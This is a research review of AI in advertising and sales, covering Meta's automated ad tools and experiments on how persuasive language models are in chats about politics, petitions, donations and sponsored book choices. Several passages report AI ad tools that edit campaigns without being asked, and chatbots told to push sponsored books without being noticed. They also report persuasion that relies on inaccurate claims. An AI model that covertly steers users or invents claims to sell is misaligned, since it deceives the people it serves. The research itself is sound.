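A new version has no record, so the software has to show it to some people to find out how well it works. Thompson sampling, a common rule for this, gives each version a share of the showings equal to the current probability that it is the best. Suppose two new jacket ads have had 1,000 showings each, and one drew 8 clicks and the other 3. The second ad has roughly a 7 percent chance of being the better one, so it gets about 7 percent of the next showings. If it keeps drawing fewer clicks, its share shrinks toward zero.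 Meta's rule is probably more complicated, because the best version depends on who is looking.

The software optimizes for the objective the shop chose, as far as the platform can record it. For a sales campaign, that usually means sales attributed to the ads, an imperfect measure. In 2026, Meta also introduced a product that uses the results to guide the next round of ads.

The shop still sets the budget and objective and can review the ads. Hale (2026) reports in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* that advertisers will need to provide only context and guidance.

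### How far Meta got toward full automation

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants ad creation to be fully automated by the end of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Could Overtake Google Search Ad Revenue In 2026, Bernstein Says* (2026). By early November Meta had launched most of the necessary parts. Its June launch alone included new tools for making and testing ads and writing their text (Hutchinson, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, 2026).

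Most of Meta's advertising money still seems to go through campaigns that people at least partly control. Meta said in July that its end-to-end Advantage+ products were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion. It reported $59.4 billion in total advertising revenue for that quarter, or about $238 billion a year, so the automated products accounted for a little under a third. Meta also reported that more than 9 million small businesses used at least one of its AI tools for making ads, but a business that accepted a single generated headline could count toward that total.

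Meta's engineers have also found that an AI agent can have too much freedom. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, quotes three of them on an agent that worked in demonstrations but "started hallucinating" (making things up) in real use. They split it into 14 specialized agents under a fixed set of rules, and only one of the new process's seven steps uses a language model's reasoning. About two-thirds of the resulting changes go through without significant human edits. The original agent may not have made ads, but the same weakness would matter in one that did.

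By early November, Meta was close to letting a small shop run a campaign without writing or drawing anything. It had not reached full automation in the stronger sense, in which most advertisers leave every step to the software.

### AI-made images and human-made images

*AI in disguise*, by Exner, Hartmann and two colleagues, is the largest independent comparison. They worked with a company that sells display ads, the picture ads beside articles on websites. Their data covered more than 7,000 advertisers, 16 billion showings and 116 million clicks, or about 7 clicks per 1,000 showings.

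The researchers looked for "sibling ads", AI-made and human-made images that the same advertiser ran under identical campaign conditions. Shops that use AI may differ from those that don't, which would make a simple comparison of AI-made and human-made ads misleading. A later version of the study, which Netzer presented in *AI in Disguise* (2026), compares 4,633 sibling ads.

The AI-made images drew more clicks, but only if they didn't look AI-made. According to a summary by the Technical University of Munich, about 59 percent of the AI-made ads looked to people as if a person might have made them. Vivid colors made people suspect AI. Large faces made them think of a human designer, although the AI images had larger faces on average.

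The sibling design is strong but weaker than a randomized experiment. The platform may have shown the two siblings to different kinds of people, as delivery software tends to do. Advertisers also presumably discard the worst images before publishing, so the study measures the combined effect of AI and human selection. And it's hard to tell whether ads lost clicks because they looked AI-made. An image with garish colors might do badly even if everyone believed a person had made it.

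Labels separate these explanations better because they change what people know about an ad without changing the picture. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a study by researchers at New York University and Emory University that tested such labels, since European Union law requires clear marking of AI content. Telling people that AI had made an ad cut clicks by 31 percent. At the average rate in Exner and colleagues' data, that would be a fall from about 7 clicks per 1,000 showings to 5. To make up for the label, an AI-made ad would have to draw 45 percent more clicks without it.

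The same study found that AI did best when it created an ad from scratch and could choose the composition, color and perspective. AI-made ads that also showed AI-designed packaging did even better on clicks and on people's stated intention to buy. A seller can use that result only if it changes the actual package, since customers will expect to receive the one in the ad.

AI and human writers seem to be about equal at writing ad text. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) tested ad copy aimed at people with particular personalities by having participants choose among ads shown side by side. The AI-written ads got 51.14 percent of the clicks and the human-written ones 48.86 percent. Product ratings were also nearly identical (4.14 and 4.13) among people open to new experiences, the personality group that allows the most direct comparison. However, participants chose among the ads because a researcher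 asked them to, which is quite unlike scrolling past ads on a phone.

All of these results concern clicks, ratings or intentions. Even the field test in *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which ran 2,000 ads in 400 campaigns, measured clicks and time spent reading the landing page. There still seems to be no randomized trial, run by someone other than the platform, that compares purchases from AI-made and human-made ads. Such a trial would be large but feasible. If one person in 1,000 buys, detecting a 10 percent difference in purchases takes about 1.6 million people per version, compared with about 220,000 for a 10 percent difference in clicks at the rate above.

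### Better variants, more variants and better matching

An automated campaign can beat a manual one for three reasons. The AI may write a better ad than a person would, it may write so many that the best of them is better, or the software may find a more suitable person for each ad. An advertiser who sees only the overall result can't tell which of these caused the improvement, and future gains depend on the cause. Extra variants bring diminishing returns, for example, while a better writer improves every variant.

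A shop could use three tests to separate the effects of writing quality, the number of ads, and matching ads to people. To test writing quality, it would compare one AI ad with one human ad, each picked at random. To test the effect of having more ads, it would compare the best of many AI ads with the best of a few. To test matching, it would show the same set of ads to two random groups, letting the software choose each person's ad in one group and choosing at random in the other.

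*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) provides some of the data for the first two. It reports field tests in which software compared messages written by people and AI, and moved traffic toward the better versions as results came in. The table covers the two smaller tests.

| | Push notification | Promotional email |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
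| AI versions | 10 | 25 |
| Human versions | 3 | 7 |
| Lead of the best AI version over the best human one | 46.7% | 36.2% |

The main study found a similar lead of 45.1 percent. Luck explains little of this, since each version reached well over 60,000 people on average. But the AI entered more than three times as many versions as the people did, which would give it an advantage even if its versions were no better on average. In that case, if response rates typically differed by 15 percent between versions, the best of 10 would beat the best of 3 by about 11 percent, and the best of 25 would beat the best of 7 by about 10 percent. The extra versions could explain the measured leads on their own only if response rates typically differed by a factor of about 1.7, which seems like too much for messages in a single campaign.

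So the AI's versions were probably better, too. They had a head start because the method learns from a company's past randomized tests, so some of the selection took place before these tests began. According to the study, the approach may not work for smaller advertisers, sales that take a long time to complete, or heavily regulated products. The study also measured opens, and a message can get people to open it without getting them to buy.

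Matching ads to people can raise the click rate even when no ad does better than another overall. Suppose half of the jacket shop's audience are hikers and half are commuters. An ad with a mountain draws clicks from 1.2 percent of the hikers and 0.8 percent of the commuters, and an ad with a rainy street does the reverse. In an ordinary A/B test both ads get 1 percent, and the shop concludes that it doesn't matter which one it runs. If software shows each person the ad their group clicks more often, the rate is 1.2 percent, a fifth higher.

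Some of the largest gains that Meta reports are of this kind. Meta said that in the second quarter of 2026, better models of users and better ranking of ads raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3 percent and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7 percent. Conversions per click therefore rose by about 7 percent, which suggests that the software was finding people more likely to buy as well as to click. An early trial that used language models to infer people's preferences raised one type of conversion on Instagram by 1 percent. Meta measured all of this itself, and the figures don't show how many of the extra buyers would have bought anyway.

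In practice the three sources overlap, because the software also learns from the ads whom to show them to. Marketing Brew's *How media buyers are navigating higher ad prices on Meta* quotes an advertising buyer who says Meta is pushing the idea that "creative is the new targeting". If cyclists click on an ad with a bicycle, the software shows it to more cyclists, even if the advertiser never specified them as an audience. Each new variant is therefore also a new way to find a group of customers, so extra variants may be worth more than in a test with a single winner.

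### Unwanted edits, false claims and near-copies

In October 2026 the online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its Meta ads that nobody at the company had made. According to Rijo, an account update had switched on a generative feature without the bookseller's knowledge, and Bookshop.org has since turned off all of Meta's AI ad features. The agency Exverus told the trade magazine Adweek that Meta's tools had added links, translated text and generated images in campaigns without anyone requesting the changes. Exverus pulled live ads to remove them.

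Meta's new contract terms would have made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features created or changed, including features that Meta had switched on itself. Under the earlier wording, advertisers were responsible for AI output only when they chose to use the tools (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*). Meta said it was merging its existing AI terms into its main ones. A business could refuse the new terms only by ceasing to use Meta's products commercially (National Law Review, 2026, *Meta's New Commercial Terms*). The terms were due on October 30. Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, reported on November 10 that Meta had put them on hold.

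Generated text sometimes includes a discount or a feature that the product doesn't have. This is more serious than an embarrassingly odd drawing, because a false claim can break the law and cheat the customer. If such a claim draws clicks, a system that tests thousands of versions and selects for clicks is likely to pick it, even if no one intends to deceive.

If a person spends a minute reading each version before it runs, 1,000 versions take about 17 hours, probably more time than the automation would save. A seller who wants a human check therefore has to limit the number of versions or have someone read only the winners before they go to the full audience. Reading only the winners takes less time, but the people in the test will already have seen any false claims.

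Ads from the same generator, or edits of the same video, tend to resemble one another, so a seller gains little by choosing among them. In the earlier example, the best of ten ordinary variants gained 1.09 percent on average. If near-copies differ half as much and the measurement error is the same, the best of 100 gains only 0.56 percent, and the best of 10,000 gains 0.86 percent. So ten different ideas are worth more than 10,000 versions of one idea, unless the large set includes a rare outlier. Advertisers who buy from Meta are already adapting their ads to software that, according to Marketing Brew, favors variety.

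If every competitor uses the same generator, their ads may start to look alike, which would give buyers no reason to choose one product over another. It is still unclear how often this happens.

### Reports from the company that sells the ads

The platform that writes, places and charges for an ad also reports how well it worked. Meta's own analysis of more than a million campaigns, cited by Marketing Brew, put advertisers' average revenue at $4.13 for each dollar they spent, 25 percent more than in 2022. Asianet Newsable reports $4.52 for Advantage+, about 22 percent more than for campaigns that advertisers set up by hand.

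A shop that keeps half of its revenue as gross profit needs $2 of extra revenue to cover each dollar of advertising. At Meta's figure of $4.13 per dollar, the shop covers its advertising if the ads caused at least 48 percent of the sales. In the TikTok comparisons, randomized experiments showed that 64 to 77 percent of the new users credited to advertising would have joined anyway. If Meta's figure consists of attributed sales, and the same share of them would have happened anyway, the ads would have brought in $0.95 to $1.49 per dollar and the shop would have lost money.

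The 22 percent advantage for automated campaigns may also reflect differences in size, product or skill between the advertisers who chose them and those who didn't. Finding more people who were about to buy anyway would raise the reported return too. Google and Meta both offer randomized lift tests that could show whether the gain is real for an individual advertiser, if it is large enough. Meta told investors that purchases from Underneat, a clothing brand in India, rose by 13 percent after it adopted Advantage+, and called this an incremental lift, but one customer that Meta picked as an example can't represent millions of others.

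Advertisers may gain little even from a real improvement, because they bid against one another. Meta's average price per ad was 12 percent higher in the second quarter than a year earlier. If the 15.7 percent rise in conversions had applied to every ad, advertisers would have got only about 3 percent more conversions per dollar. The two figures cover different ads and periods, and Meta attributes part of the price rise to exchange rates and the economy. Still, better predictions tend to lead to higher bids in an auction, and much of the gain then goes to the platform.

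Prices also account for much of Meta's growth. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue rose 26 percent, with 10 percent more ads shown and a 14 percent higher price per ad. This is good evidence that advertisers value the ads more than they used to, but much weaker evidence that the ads have become better at changing people's minds.

### Advertisements inside AI assistants

AI assistants give advertisers a new place to appear, next to or within the answer to a question. Google has shown ads in the AI-written summaries on its search pages since 2024. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would begin testing ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest plans. The labeled ads would appear below the answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation, and OpenAI said they would not influence the answer.

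In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can shop for its users. According to wallstreet-online's *Meta liefert starke Zahlen* (2026), more than ten million people in the United States and Canada used it in its first six weeks. More than a quarter of them used it for shopping, with an average order above $200. Zuckerberg expects that Muse could eventually earn more per user than Facebook or Instagram through subscriptions, advertising and sales.

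Advertisers would like assistants for the same reason they like search engines. A person who asks for a waterproof jacket under $200 has stated her need, so the software doesn't have to infer it from her past clicks. The assistant can also use what she said earlier in the conversation, perhaps that she cycles to work and dislikes hoods. If it also completed the purchase, the platform could record the sale without a conversion pixel.

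But a person who has just asked for a jacket is also likely to buy one without any ad, like the eBay customers who typed the company's name into a search engine. Suppose 50,000 such people see one brand's ad and 50,000 others see none. In the first group 3 percent buy that brand, and in the second 2 percent do. The brand could credit the ad with up to 1,500 sales, although the ad caused only 500 of them. Some or all of those 500 buyers would otherwise have bought a jacket from a competitor. The ad would then have been very profitable for the brand without leading anyone to buy a jacket they didn't already want.

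A randomized test of such ads would need relatively few people, because so many of them are ready to buy. Detecting the difference between purchase rates of 2 and 3 percent takes only about 3,100 people in each group, a tiny fraction of Muse's users. No randomized test measuring purchases rather than clicks seems to have been published yet. Until one is, nobody outside the platforms can say whether an ad beside an assistant's answer works better than one beside a list of search results.

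Labeling an ad and keeping it below the answer also limits what it can do. Without those limits, the assistant could recommend the sponsored jacket in its answer, and the person might mistake that for impartial advice. Selling placement in the answer would probably increase sales in the short run, but people might stop trusting the answers. The incentive to try it grows with the share of the assistant's revenue that comes from advertisers.

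## AI systems that persuade in conversation

An advertisement is finished before anyone sees it, even if an AI system made it for a particular kind of person, so it can't respond to a shopper who suspects that the jacket in the picture is too warm for cycling. A chatbot can ask how far she rides and suggest a thinner jacket. She also tells the chatbot things that a conversion pixel doesn't record, such as why she returned her last jacket, and she spends more time with it than with an ad. A thirty-second commercial has room for roughly 75 words. In one recent set of experiments, the AI wrote about 1,900 words to each person in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

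Shops have always had salespeople who could persuade in conversation, but each could talk to only one customer at a time. A language model can talk to many at once. Most of the evidence on how well language models persuade comes from politics, where researchers can measure a change of opinion within minutes. Only a few experiments measure purchases.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to move their rating in a set direction. The chats moved ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

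Chatting with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed people's opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word argument by the same model, a gap of 2.9 points. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figure was 52 percent. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained. But the people who chatted spent about nine minutes on the subject, while reading 200 words takes about one minute, so the extra effect may have come from the volume of argument as much as from the model's answers to their objections.

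Larger models persuaded better, but each tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training added only about 1.6 points. Developers' changes to a model after initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were presumably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from using 100 times as much computation in initial training.

The researchers also trained some models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Sellers also make variants and pick the best, but here the cycle ran within a single conversation. Picking the best of 12 applies about 3.6 bits of optimization power, or about 25 bits over a seven-turn chat.

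This selection added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models but only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the commercial models' 12 drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much, as with near-copies of an ad. The prediction is also only a proxy for persuasion. Still, the method raised the effect of a model with 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small seller could afford to run such a model but would have trouble collecting tens of thousands of conversations with known results.

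Giving models information about a person in advance made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models the person's earlier rating and reasons for it, or trained them on details such as age, gender and party. This raised the effect by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point.

An earlier experiment by Francesco Salvi and three colleagues had suggested much more. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in revised form in 2025, had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81.7 percent higher than with a human debater. If 30 percent of people reach some level of agreement after debating a human, about 44 percent would reach it after debating GPT-4 with that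 information. Without the information, the odds were only 21.3 percent higher, a difference that chance could explain.

That study had 150 debates per condition, so its confidence interval is wide, from 26 to 161 percent. The winner's curse, the tendency of statistically significant results from small studies to overstate effects, probably inflated its result. The much larger 2025 study is more reliable.

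### Factual claims and their accuracy

Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. That instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values, or to listen patiently as some canvassers do, worked less well than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

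The most persuasive models and instructions also produced more errors. Across all the chats, 81 percent of claims passed an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move opinions by about 16 points, and nearly 30 percent of the claims in those chats were inaccurate.

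The errors don't seem to have persuaded anyone. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. Training a chatbot on sales alone would therefore carry the same risk as selecting ads on clicks, unless the seller checked the chatbot's claims against the catalog.

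### Competing against people who are trying

Comparisons between AI and human persuaders used to conflict. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies found language models at least as persuasive as people while others found them less persuasive, and attributes much of the disagreement to context. In many early studies, the human persuaders also had little reason to try hard.

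*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, with people who were paid for successful persuasion. Participants took a ten-question quiz with a bonus for correct answers, while a partner in a chat window argued for one answer to each question, which was wrong about half the time. The partner was Claude for 354 participants and a person for another 354. Participants chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent of the time with a person. Claude's lead was bigger for wrong answers (46 against 35 percent) than for right ones (89 against 85 percent), which many people would have chosen anyway. Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, apparently as people found its advice unreliable. The human persuaders' influence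 didn't fade, although they had also been told to argue for wrong answers on some questions.

These persuaders were ordinary people recruited online. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited more skilled ones. They selected the best 87 of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. They also hired 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters later had about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old chats. The researchers also hired professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on British policy issues, compared with a neutral chat. The people being persuaded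 didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 people who competed in the first two studies did reliably better than the average AI. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to wait 92 seconds and write about 50 words per reply, as the debaters did. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12, so its advantage over experts seems to have come mostly from volume. People couldn't paste in text during the experiment, and a salesperson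 with prepared answers could have narrowed the gap.

In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the chats. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is a large loss for a political campaign, but it matters less to a seller, who needs the effect to last only until the customer pays or, if returns are easy, until the return period ends.

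### Petitions and donations

Changing someone's opinion turned out to be quite different from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a chat of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

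The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but the second study also found no clear relationship. Supplying facts about the issue, for example, was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

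The chats mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but mostly produced signatures from people who already agreed. In this respect they resembled the Dutch lottery's reminders. The findings imply that a chatbot that is good at changing customers' opinions of a brand may not be the one that sells the most.

Hackenburg and Wagner's team also compared AI with professional fundraisers at winning real donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of 2,888 people chatted with a canvasser, with the model Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a neutral topic, and could then give away any part of a £1 bonus. People who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the neutral group, and those who talked with Claude gave about 21 pence more. The difference between the canvassers and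 Claude was 14.7 pence, with a margin of error of about 3.4 pence.

When people got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The size of the first effect also seems to depend heavily on the setting, since the chats in the petition research raised donations by only 8 pence. In both cases people were giving away small sums they had received minutes earlier, which is easier than spending their own wages.

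### Choosing and buying products

The most direct test of a selling chatbot is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a Kindle book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. The table shows the results for each of five versions of the shop. The last column shows how well people could name the promoted books afterward, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

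| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

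Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the rate. The rate was 5.7 points lower with labels, which could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 points. Hiding the intention made the chatbot harder to detect but reduced its persuasive success by a third.

The researchers then offered each person a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference among the five versions. So the chatbot changed which book people picked but didn't make them value having a book more. If 350 of every 1,000 people kept their book, and sponsored books were kept as often as others, the sponsors would get about 78 sales with the search page and 214 with the persuading chatbot, but the shop would sell 350 books either way. When people learned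 which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the versions with persuasion and 1 point with the search page.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on real purchases. In the autumn of 2023, a large international shopping platform ran the experiment on 44,614 customers who had asked a question before buying. It gave a random two-thirds an AI chatbot and the others an automatic notice that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent, mainly because more people bought, and it did not worsen return rates or ratings.

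This is the best evidence that an AI conversation can increase total spending, but the estimate is imprecise. The average customer in the experiment spent $1.86, and spending varied so widely that the true gain could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 percent. The chatbot was also compared with no reply at all. A customer who asks whether a charger fits her phone and gets an answer is more likely to buy it, even if nobody tries to persuade her. The platform kept the transcripts confidential, so Fang and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of information from that of persuasion.

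Customers may also object to the seller being a machine. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues, in which chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers, but purchases fell by almost 80 percent if customers learned at the outset that they were talking to a bot. Those chatbots were much weaker than current ones, and people were less used to them. Shoppers in the book experiment knew they were using a chatbot, and more than half still followed its advice when they also knew that it was promoting certain books. But they were choosing a free book, which is a smaller decision than renewing a loan.

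### Buyers who can leave

Nearly all participants in these experiments, apart from the platform's customers, were paid and might otherwise have left early. Those in the 2025 opinion study could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet stayed for seven on average, so they found the chats at least tolerable. But they had agreed to take part before they knew the subject, while a shopper has to decide to start the conversation.

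Most visitors to online shops don't chat with a chatbot. Tannenbaum, whose company sells one, reports that only about 8 percent of visitors to 100 websites typed even one message to it. He also reports that it raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent, but nobody independent has reviewed that figure. Suppose the 8 percent who chat account for a quarter of a shop's sales, since people with questions are often close to buying. If a chatbot raises their spending by 16.3 percent, as on Fang and colleagues' platform, the shop's total sales rise by about 4 percent. That is slightly more than the 3 percent Browne and Swarbrick Jones found for low-stock messages, and far less than one might expect from the book experiment.

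Getting people into a conversation may therefore matter more than improving the conversation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about petitions, because eight quite different strategies all raised signing by 16 to 24 points.

### Sellers who compete

In all these experiments, each person talked with only one persuader. A real shopper may hear from several sellers, and their effects can cancel out. If five publishers each owned a fifth of the book catalog and had equally good chatbots, each would on average be back at 20 percent of readers, since they couldn't all sell to 61 percent. Total sales would rise only if the conversations made more people want a book, and in that experiment they didn't.

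Competition could also make false claims less useful, since a rival's chatbot would have a reason to correct them. People rarely correct such claims on their own. In the 2026 opinion study, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were wrong.

If shoppers use one assistant instead of visiting several sellers' chatbots, sellers would have to pay to have the assistant favor them. Much of the gain from its persuasiveness would then go to the company that runs it, as in an advertising auction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues likewise argue that when both sides of a political campaign have access to the best systems, the advantage can pass to whoever builds them.

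### Whether persuasiveness is still rising

The 2025 study found that larger models were more persuasive overall, but the pattern was much weaker among models whose commercial developers had done the final training. For those models, a tenfold increase in computation added an estimated 0.3 points, with a range of −1.2 to +1.9.

The most persuasive commercial model in that study moved opinions by 11.8 points. A year later, a group of models that included much newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved them by about 13 points. That small rise may not be real, because the 2025 figure is an average over eight kinds of instruction, while the 2026 models all used the best one, and the issues were different.

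In the book experiment, the five models, which ranged from GPT-5.2 to the openly available Qwen3, didn't differ reliably. But each version of the shop had only about 80 people per model, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 15 points.

In text chats, the AI's advantage may also be limited by how much people will read, if that advantage comes from the number of claims it makes. Going from 12 claims to 37 per conversation added about 4 points. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 1,900 words take about eight of the 14 minutes. Tripling the volume again would take 24 minutes of reading, which few shoppers would tolerate. Better models could still choose more convincing claims, and the selection method from the 2025 study shows that training for persuasion can help.

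So persuasiveness in a single text chat is probably still rising, but slowly. This evidence covers only models available by May 2026, and nobody has yet tested successive generations of models in the same purchase experiment. It also provides little information about the effect of an assistant that talks with the same person every day. The effect might build with repeated conversations, or people might learn to discount the advice, as Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did within ten questions.

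## Whether audiences have become harder to persuade

Resistance that builds over decades is much harder to observe than resistance within a single conversation, because the advertisements, products and media change along with the audience. The cleanest test would be to show the same advertisements to similar people every ten years, but nobody seems to have done this. The 1970 repeat of Haire's shopping lists came close, but it measured a prejudice about instant coffee rather than the effect of an advertisement.

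Researchers have a few indicators with long histories. If sellers' skill had grown faster than people's resistance, most of these indicators should have risen, but other factors also affect each one.

| Indicator | Expected change if sellers were pulling ahead | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising elasticity | Rises | Age of the products, type of data, statistical method, which results reach print |
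| Click rate | Rises | Number, price and position of the advertisements |
| Recall | Rises, if people remember what persuades them | Length and number of commercials |
| Blocking and avoidance | Unclear, since people may welcome effective advertising or flee it | How cheap and easy it is to avoid advertising |
| Share of GDP | Rises, if firms spend more when advertising works better | Price competition, what the totals include |

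### Pooled estimates of elasticity

Researchers have pooled published estimates of advertising elasticity several times, and the average has fallen. In 1984 Gert Assmus, John Farley and Donald Lehmann found an average short-term elasticity of 0.22. *How Well Does Advertising Work?* (2011), the published version of the study by Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, found a short-term elasticity of 0.12 and a long-term elasticity of 0.24, compared with the long-term 0.41 implied by the 1984 work. The 2025 study by Korkames and colleagues puts the short-term figure at 0.0008. If a brand with $100 million in sales advertised 10 percent more, it would sell an extra $2.2 million at an elasticity of 0.22 and an extra $8,000 at 0.0008.

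This doesn't show that people stopped responding to advertising. Each average covers decades of research, and the periods overlap. The 2011 figure, for example, draws on studies published between 1960 and 2008. To find a trend in how audiences respond, researchers have to check whether later estimates within one pool are lower than earlier ones.

The 2009 draft of a meta-analysis by Sethuraman and colleagues described the average advertising elasticity as "relatively stable" between 1964 and 2004, but the published version reported a decline. The draft used 872 short-term estimates and the published version 751, so the trend may depend on which estimates are included.

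A change in the mix of studies can also create a trend, even if buyers respond exactly as before. Sethuraman and colleagues found higher elasticities in yearly data than in quarterly or daily data, and higher ones for new products than for mature ones. If the elasticity stayed at 0.15 in yearly data and 0.10 in weekly data, and the share of studies using yearly data fell from 80 to 20 percent, with the rest using weekly data, the average would fall from 0.14 to 0.11. A statistical model can adjust only for the differences between studies that researchers have recorded.

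### How 0.09 shrinks to 0.0008

Korkames and colleagues collected 538 elasticities (496 short-term and 42 long-term) from 40 studies. They averaged them in four ways, each with a stronger correction than the last.

| Method | What it does | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Counts every estimate equally | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Random-effects average | Gives precise estimates more weight, but allows for real differences between studies | 0.02 | 0.08 |
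| Weighting by precision alone | Gives precise estimates much more weight | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Correction for publication selection | Also removes the part of the effect that grows with the standard error | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

Suppose one study has a standard error of 0.01 and another has one of 0.10. The simple average counts them equally, the random-effects average gives the precise study about 34 times as much weight, and weighting by precision alone gives it 100 times as much. The short-term average is 0.09 with the first method, 0.02 with the second and 0.004 with the third, because the precise studies found very small effects and the imprecise ones found large effects.

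Publication selection bias would produce this pattern, because an elasticity estimate with a standard error of 0.05 has to be about 0.10 to be statistically significant, while one with a standard error of 0.005 needs to be only 0.01. The last correction therefore fits a line relating the estimated elasticities to their standard errors and uses the elasticity on that line where the standard error is zero.

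For the short-term estimates, the line rises by 1.90 for each unit of standard error. If advertising had no effect and only significant positive results were published, the slope would be about 2.34, so the observed slope is not far from the worst case. Multiplying the average standard error of about 0.053 by 1.90 gives an exaggeration of about 0.10, roughly as large as the simple average of the estimates.

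The correction could remove some real effect along with the bias. If advertising works better for new products, and studies of new products use small data sets, the correction would remove part of that real difference as publication bias. Korkames and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for up to 25 features of the studies, and their preferred model gave elasticities between 0.003 and 0.10, depending on the product, medium and type of data. They also averaged only the estimates from studies with a good chance of detecting a real effect, which gave a short-term elasticity of 0.02. That is 25 times 0.0008 but still statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that earlier averages were too high is strong, but 0.0008 is at the low end of the plausible values.

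### The reported rise over time

Korkames and colleagues conclude that advertising has become more effective over the decades, and that better statistical methods explain why the published averages fell. They estimate that elasticities rose by 0.00004 a year, which they say implies an increase of 0.02 over the 50-year history of the research. But at that rate the increase would be 0.002, a tenth of what they report.

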